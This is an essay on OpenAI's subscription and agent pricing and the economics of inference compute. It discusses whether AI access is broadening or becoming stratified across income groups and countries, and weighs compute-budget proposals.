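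Many Slashdot readers thought $20,000 a month was absurd. One pointed out that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $60,000 to $120,000 a year, so the same money would pay for two to four of them. Others replied that benefits and office space can double the cost of an employee, and that software works much faster than a person. Which side was right depends on whether the agent can do a researcher's work, which can't be judged from its monthly price.

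OpenAI has since put agents into its ordinary subscriptions. At DevDay it introduced "dots", personal agents that run continuously in the background. OpenAI lists a dot as a feature of Pro, with no separate fee, so an individual needs at least the $100 plan to get one. OpenAI counts a dot's usage separately from the subscriber's main allowance, and Sottiaux said in October that it would keep offering extended limits on dots "for now". At launch, Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't get one.

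That is a twentieth of the lowest price in The Information's report. A dot may be a much weaker product than the one OpenAI had in mind, and $100 covers only a limited amount of its work.

Large customers can still easily spend $20,000 a month, since OpenAI bills many of them by the token. At GPT-6.2 Astra's weighted average price of $16 per million tokens, $20,000 buys 1.25 billion tokens. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, is probably the closest thing on OpenAI's enterprise rate card to a PhD-level research agent. It costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, 50% more than GPT-6 Astra did, and is available only to organizations OpenAI has approved.

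OpenAI's own staff use far more AI than its monthly plans would suggest. According to the company's figures for August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 20 working days, that comes to at least $12,000 for the median researcher, which is more than the reported price of the software agent, and at least $140,000 for the researcher at the 90th percentile, about seven times the price of the PhD-level agent.

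These sums aren't directly comparable with subscription fees. A subscriber may get more than $200 worth of tokens for $200, and if OpenAI valued its researchers' usage at list prices, its real cost was lower. But the sums show how heavily skilled people will use AI when they don't pay for it themselves. Usage also varies widely within a single company, where the 90th percentile was more than ten times the median.

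### Why better answers cost so much more

Altman's first observation, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, explains a good deal of this. For compute alone, the rule is

ability = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each gain of b then takes ten times as much compute as the last. Ten is a convenient choice, and any multiple greater than one gives the same pattern.

Suppose a basic answer uses 1 cent of compute and each step up in quality uses ten times as much, so answers at the next three levels use 10 cents, $1 and $10. A seller who spends all of a customer's $20 a month on compute can provide 2,000 basic answers, 200 at the second level, 20 at the third, or 2 at the top.

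For $200, ten times as much as $20, a customer can get ten times as many answers or the same number of answers one step better. For $500, 25 times as much as $20, the same number of answers can be about 1.4 steps better. An 80-fold increase in compute improves them by only about 1.9 steps. A customer may gladly pay ten times as much if one more step makes the difference between a working program and a broken one, but most people asking for a recipe wouldn't.

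If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the basic answer costs a tenth of a cent and the best one costs $1, which is still 1,000 times as much. OpenAI can therefore keep selling a $500 plan even as every level gets cheaper.

The formula is a simplification, because better algorithms can raise ability without more compute, and a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one, as GPT-6.1 Sol nearly did. It explains why a seller would offer answers at different prices, but not why the seller would put limits on a monthly plan. Differences between customers matter more in explaining those limits.

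In an invented example, 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month. Ninety of them use $50 of compute and ten use $2,000. OpenAI takes in $20,000 and spends $24,500, so it loses money even though nine out of ten customers are very profitable. Raising the price may make the loss worse, because light users are the first to leave. The example fits Altman's January 2025 statement that people were using Pro more than he had expected.

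A person can only type so many questions in a day, which limits what a chat subscription costs to provide. But an agent can work all night, and one customer can run many at once, so an unlimited plan for agents could cost OpenAI an almost unlimited amount. It makes sense that OpenAI offers unlimited text chats even to free users but limits Work and Codex on every plan.

A seller in this position can cap usage, charge heavy users more or bill by the token. OpenAI does all three. It sets weekly allowances, sells larger ones on the more expensive Pro plans and offers credits to people who run out.

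A chip shortage adds to the pressure. OpenAI can't quickly add computing power when a new model turns out to be popular, so it has to decide who gets to use what it has. Altman had warned investors about this kind of shortage in March. In September OpenAI turned away new Pro 200 customers for almost three weeks, then launched a plan at two and a half times the price. Ultrafast probably fits this explanation too, since answering one customer faster usually means sharing each chip among fewer people.

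Cost and scarcity only partly explain the prices. Altman picked the $200 price himself and misjudged the costs, and the $20 price came from a quick test of what people would pay. Pro 100 matched a rival's price. OpenAI dropped a planned cut to Pro 200 within a month of announcing it, which suggests that it had some room to be more generous and had underestimated how angry its customers would be. Like airlines and software companies, OpenAI has good reason to charge more to customers who will pay more, whatever the service costs to provide.

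We therefore can't tell from the price of a $500 subscription how much is cost and how much is profit. In January 2025, Pro wasn't helping to pay for the free tier, because OpenAI was losing money on its $200 customers as well. Expensive tiers may help pay for it today, which is a common defense of them, but the price alone doesn't show whether they do.

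## Whether access is widening or stratifying

Far more people use AI than two years ago, but Altman himself says the gap between ordinary people and the most advanced users is growing. People who think access is widening and people who think it is stratifying agree on most of the facts, but disagree mainly about whether being behind matters when everyone is making progress.

### More users in more places

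OpenAI said at DevDay that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, as Constantin reported. That is roughly one in seven people on Earth.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard, traced the chatbot's growth from its launch to July 2025, by which time about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. Growth was faster in lower-income countries. To protect privacy, software classified what people were asking for in 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The study also estimated users' gender from their names. In early 2023 about 80 percent of weekly users had typically male names, but by July 2025 just over half had typically female ones, as Harvard Gazette (2025) reported.

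Both trends continue in OpenAI's 2026 data. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the fastest relative growth since July 2023 was in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in the second quarter of 2026.

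Use of AI can grow faster in a poor country than in a rich one while the gap between them widens. Suppose it rises from 1 person in 100 to 10 in the poor country, and from 20 to 50 in the rich one. The poor country's growth is tenfold and the rich country's 2.5-fold, but the gap has widened from 19 people in 100 to 40. A country can also climb several places in a ranking without getting much closer to the top. So OpenAI's data show that use is growing quickly in poorer countries, but it's less clear that they are catching up.

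The free product has also improved. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free users, removed the limit on text chats and added a "Think" button that gives Luna more time on hard questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a test on financial, medical and legal questions. Responses with at least one factual error were 62 percent less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free model, and 68 percent less common with Sol, the model for paying users. Developers paid 25 times as much per token for Sol as for Luna. OpenAI ran the test itself and it covers only factual errors, but it's the best evidence here that a cheap model is good enough for everyday questions.

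OpenAI argues that ads and premium plans make this possible. Friar describes a cycle in which revenue pays for research and infrastructure, which then bring better AI to people everywhere. This is plausible for chat. A 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.03 cents at GPT-6 Luna's API price, so someone who asks ten a day uses about 9 cents' worth a month. For 1.2 billion such people, the bill would be about $108 million a month with Luna and $8.6 billion with GPT-6.2 Astra. These are list prices, and real conversations are often longer, but they suggest why OpenAI can afford to give everyone unlimited chats with Luna and not with Astra.

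### Paying for better answers

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the most important argument on the other side before most of today's expensive plans existed. Companies used to improve their models mainly by spending more on training. They paid that cost once and every customer got the result, so people had become used to a dollar a day buying everyone the same quality of AI, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everybody else, and that no amount of money can buy a better one.

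Ord argued that inference compute ends this equality, because a customer with more money can buy more of it. He suggested a rough rule for the size of the effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Under this rule, a customer who pays for 100 times as much inference gets about the same benefit as 25 times as much pre-training would give.

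He also warned against relying too much on such formulas. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers someone can check, such as math and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. It helps less with questions that people answer by intuition, and many techniques stop working beyond a certain point.

OpenAI's plans bear out only part of Ord's prediction. A $20 subscriber can use the company's best public model in Work and Codex, so roughly his dollar a day still buys the same model as $500 a month, with less usage. Free users get a different model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* pointed out that the Think button only makes Luna reason longer, so free users no longer have access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models in chat. OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the model it replaced. The Decoder agreed but stood by its point, adding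 that many people don't notice the difference because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT".

With agents, however, a subscriber with a larger allowance can get better results from the same model, not just more use of it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. Someone with many agents can try several approaches to a problem at once, and the paper cites evidence that this helps more on harder tasks. The gains may shrink quickly if the agents are all alike, since they tend to produce the same ideas.

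Altman's own premises make this more worrying. If value grows super-exponentially, each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the value by more than the last one did. Suppose a $10 answer is worth $30 to its buyer, a $100 answer is worth $900 and a $1,000 answer is worth $54,000. The value rises 30-fold and then 60-fold, so people who can spend more get a better return, with the value per dollar rising from $3 to $9 to $54.

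If all prices then fall tenfold, a customer with $10 can buy the answer worth $900, and one with $100 can buy the answer worth $54,000. The poorer customer gets 30 times as much value as before. But the richer customer, who used to get 30 times as much value as the poorer one, now gets 60 times as much. If Altman is right about value, cheap AI could make everyone better off while widening the gap between richer and poorer customers.

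This example is limited evidence because its values are invented and Altman is talking about value to society, much of which the buyer may not keep. If a company spends $100 million on compute to find a cure, patients benefit too. For many tasks, such as finding out how long to boil an egg, spending more soon stops improving the answer. Sharp and colleagues similarly say that a "good-enough" tier may serve most basic uses of agents. They expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

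Usage already looks somewhat stratified. OpenAI said at DevDay that more than 35 million people a week build with Work and Codex, which is about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The leading AI companies also use stronger models internally than they sell, so customers can't buy access to the best ones at any price. Ord foresaw this too, warning that companies could use large amounts of inference to train better models, greatly improving their best AI without anyone outside knowing.

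### When being behind matters

A parent who asks ChatGPT about a child's fever is no worse off because a banker has a better model. The benefit to the parent depends on whether the answer is right, and whether the alternative was a doctor or nobody. The case that access is widening seems to me much stronger for health questions, homework and translation, and Altman tends to mention these kinds of use.

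Contests are different. If a tenant's agent negotiates the rent with a landlord's agent, the tenant can lose money because the landlord's agent is better, however good the tenant's is. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that the weaker side predictably loses when agents of unequal ability negotiate. Lawsuits, financial trading and competition between companies work similarly. Altman accepts this for companies that compete with unequal amounts of compute.

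People and companies were unequal before they had agents. A large firm already has lawyers and pricing software, while most of its customers have neither. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for consumers. They could also fill in forms for people who struggle to claim benefits. Even if a cheap agent loses to an expensive one, its owner might still be better off than with no agent.

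### How long free users wait

Paying subscribers' lead over free users matters less if it is short. In December 2024, unlimited use of the reasoning model o1 cost $200 a month. Twenty months later, in August 2026, free users got unlimited text chats and the Think button. This comparison assumes that GPT-5.6 Luna is at least as good as o1. That is likely after so much progress, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare them. The comparison also leaves out the expanded version of o1 that Pro subscribers had.

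Altman's tenfold rule gives a similar figure. If the price of a given level of AI falls by a factor of r each year, a gap of 80-fold, like the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Luna, takes

log(80) / log(r) years

to close. At tenfold a year that is about 23 months. At fivefold, closer to what researchers measured on science questions and software problems, it is about 33 months. So free users might get something like today's Astra in late 2028 or in 2029, by which time paying customers will presumably have something much better.

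The wait for free users looks far shorter when measured by model name, because different models share the name GPT-6. Paying users began to get GPT-6 Sol in chat on 7 October 2026, and free users began to get GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026).

New free models also don't always improve in every way. The same article describes an OpenAI safety test of whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18. GPT-6 Luna scored only 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely on AI more heavily, so weaknesses like this may matter more for them.

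### Cheaper rivals

OpenAI can't charge whatever it likes if customers can get the same thing elsewhere. Hours before GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's chat users, Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at a tenth of its predecessor's price. 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna placed behind both Haiku and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese company best known for open-weight models, on a general intelligence ranking.

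Open-weight models limit profits especially firmly, but competition can't push their price much below the cost of running them. Ord argued that open-weight models become less valuable when ability depends on inference, because downloading a model saves the user the cost of training it but not the cost of generating long answers. Sharp and colleagues add that users then need computing power and engineers, which favors those who already have money.

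Cheap rivals probably hold down the price of ordinary AI. They have less effect on the price of the best answers, because no rival may have matched them yet and because producing those answers takes a lot of compute, whoever sells them.

### Money and skill

Price alone can't explain why only about 3 percent of users build with Work and Codex, since free users can also use both, within limits. Many people don't need an agent, or don't know what to do with one. Usage varies widely even among OpenAI's own researchers, whose jobs differ but who don't pay for the tools, so price doesn't explain why some of them use the tools less.

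There is some evidence that people learn by using AI. OpenAI found that users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI counted the total kinds of task a person had ever tried, which can only go up.

Better design could also reduce the need for skill. Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, described OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT from a chatbot that waits for questions into an assistant that understands a person's goals and helps with less prompting. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to give agents complex jobs in ordinary language. They also cite workplace studies in which less experienced staff became more productive with AI. But people in those studies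 used AI as a tool, and the finding may not hold when agents do whole jobs by themselves.

If using AI takes less skill, money may become more of a barrier. Someone who can't think of a use for ten agents loses nothing by having only one. But once software makes it easy to put ten to work, people who can't afford them are at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's usage data can't show how much paying customers gain. Its reports combine Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, and *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also excludes Codex and the products OpenAI sells to companies and schools, where much of the heaviest use probably happens. Comparing free and paying users would be misleading anyway, because people who pay are likely to be richer and already more interested in AI. A fairer test would be to give paid plans to randomly chosen free users and see whether their work, grades or earnings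 improved.

### Whether a compute budget would close the gap

Some of Altman's critics doubt that anyone will keep the promise of wide access once AI becomes powerful enough. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a line-by-line response to Altman's June 2025 essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why, given history, anyone would expect people to spread the power of superintelligence voluntarily. He also asks how Altman's wish to keep superintelligence from being too concentrated in any one country fits with talk of America having to win the race. He thinks a very rich society would treat its poorer members fairly well, but notes that nothing would force its elite to do so.

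*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, is much friendlier to Altman's optimism, but it calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and reads his essay partly as an attempt to calm public fears about AI.

Neither critic shows that Altman is insincere. But free access does depend on OpenAI's decisions, and the company has changed even its $200 plan at short notice. A compute budget guaranteed by governments could give people a right to AI that a company couldn't withdraw.

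How far an allotment of AI for everyone would narrow the gap depends on its size. Suppose one person spends $10 a month on AI and another spends $10,000. The second spends 1,000 times as much, which puts them three steps of ability ahead if each step takes ten times the compute. Giving everyone an allotment worth $100 a month would bring the totals to $110 and $10,100, a ratio of about 92, and reduce the gap to roughly two steps. Reducing it to one step would take an allotment of $1,100 a month.

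For 8 billion people, $100 a month comes to $9.6 trillion a year. An allotment of $1,100 a month would cost about $106 trillion a year, nearly the output of the world economy. Even a Plus subscription for everyone would cost about $1.9 trillion a year.

Falling prices would make it cheaper to give everyone a fixed amount of AI, but not to narrow the gap between the rich person and everyone else. Keeping that gap at two steps would still take $100 a month per person, because the rich person's money would also buy more AI.

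If people could sell their allotments, those who most needed cash would probably sell to those who most wanted compute, so the budget would make the poor richer but do little to narrow the gap in access to AI. Banning sales would leave the compute with its owners, including many who had little use for it.
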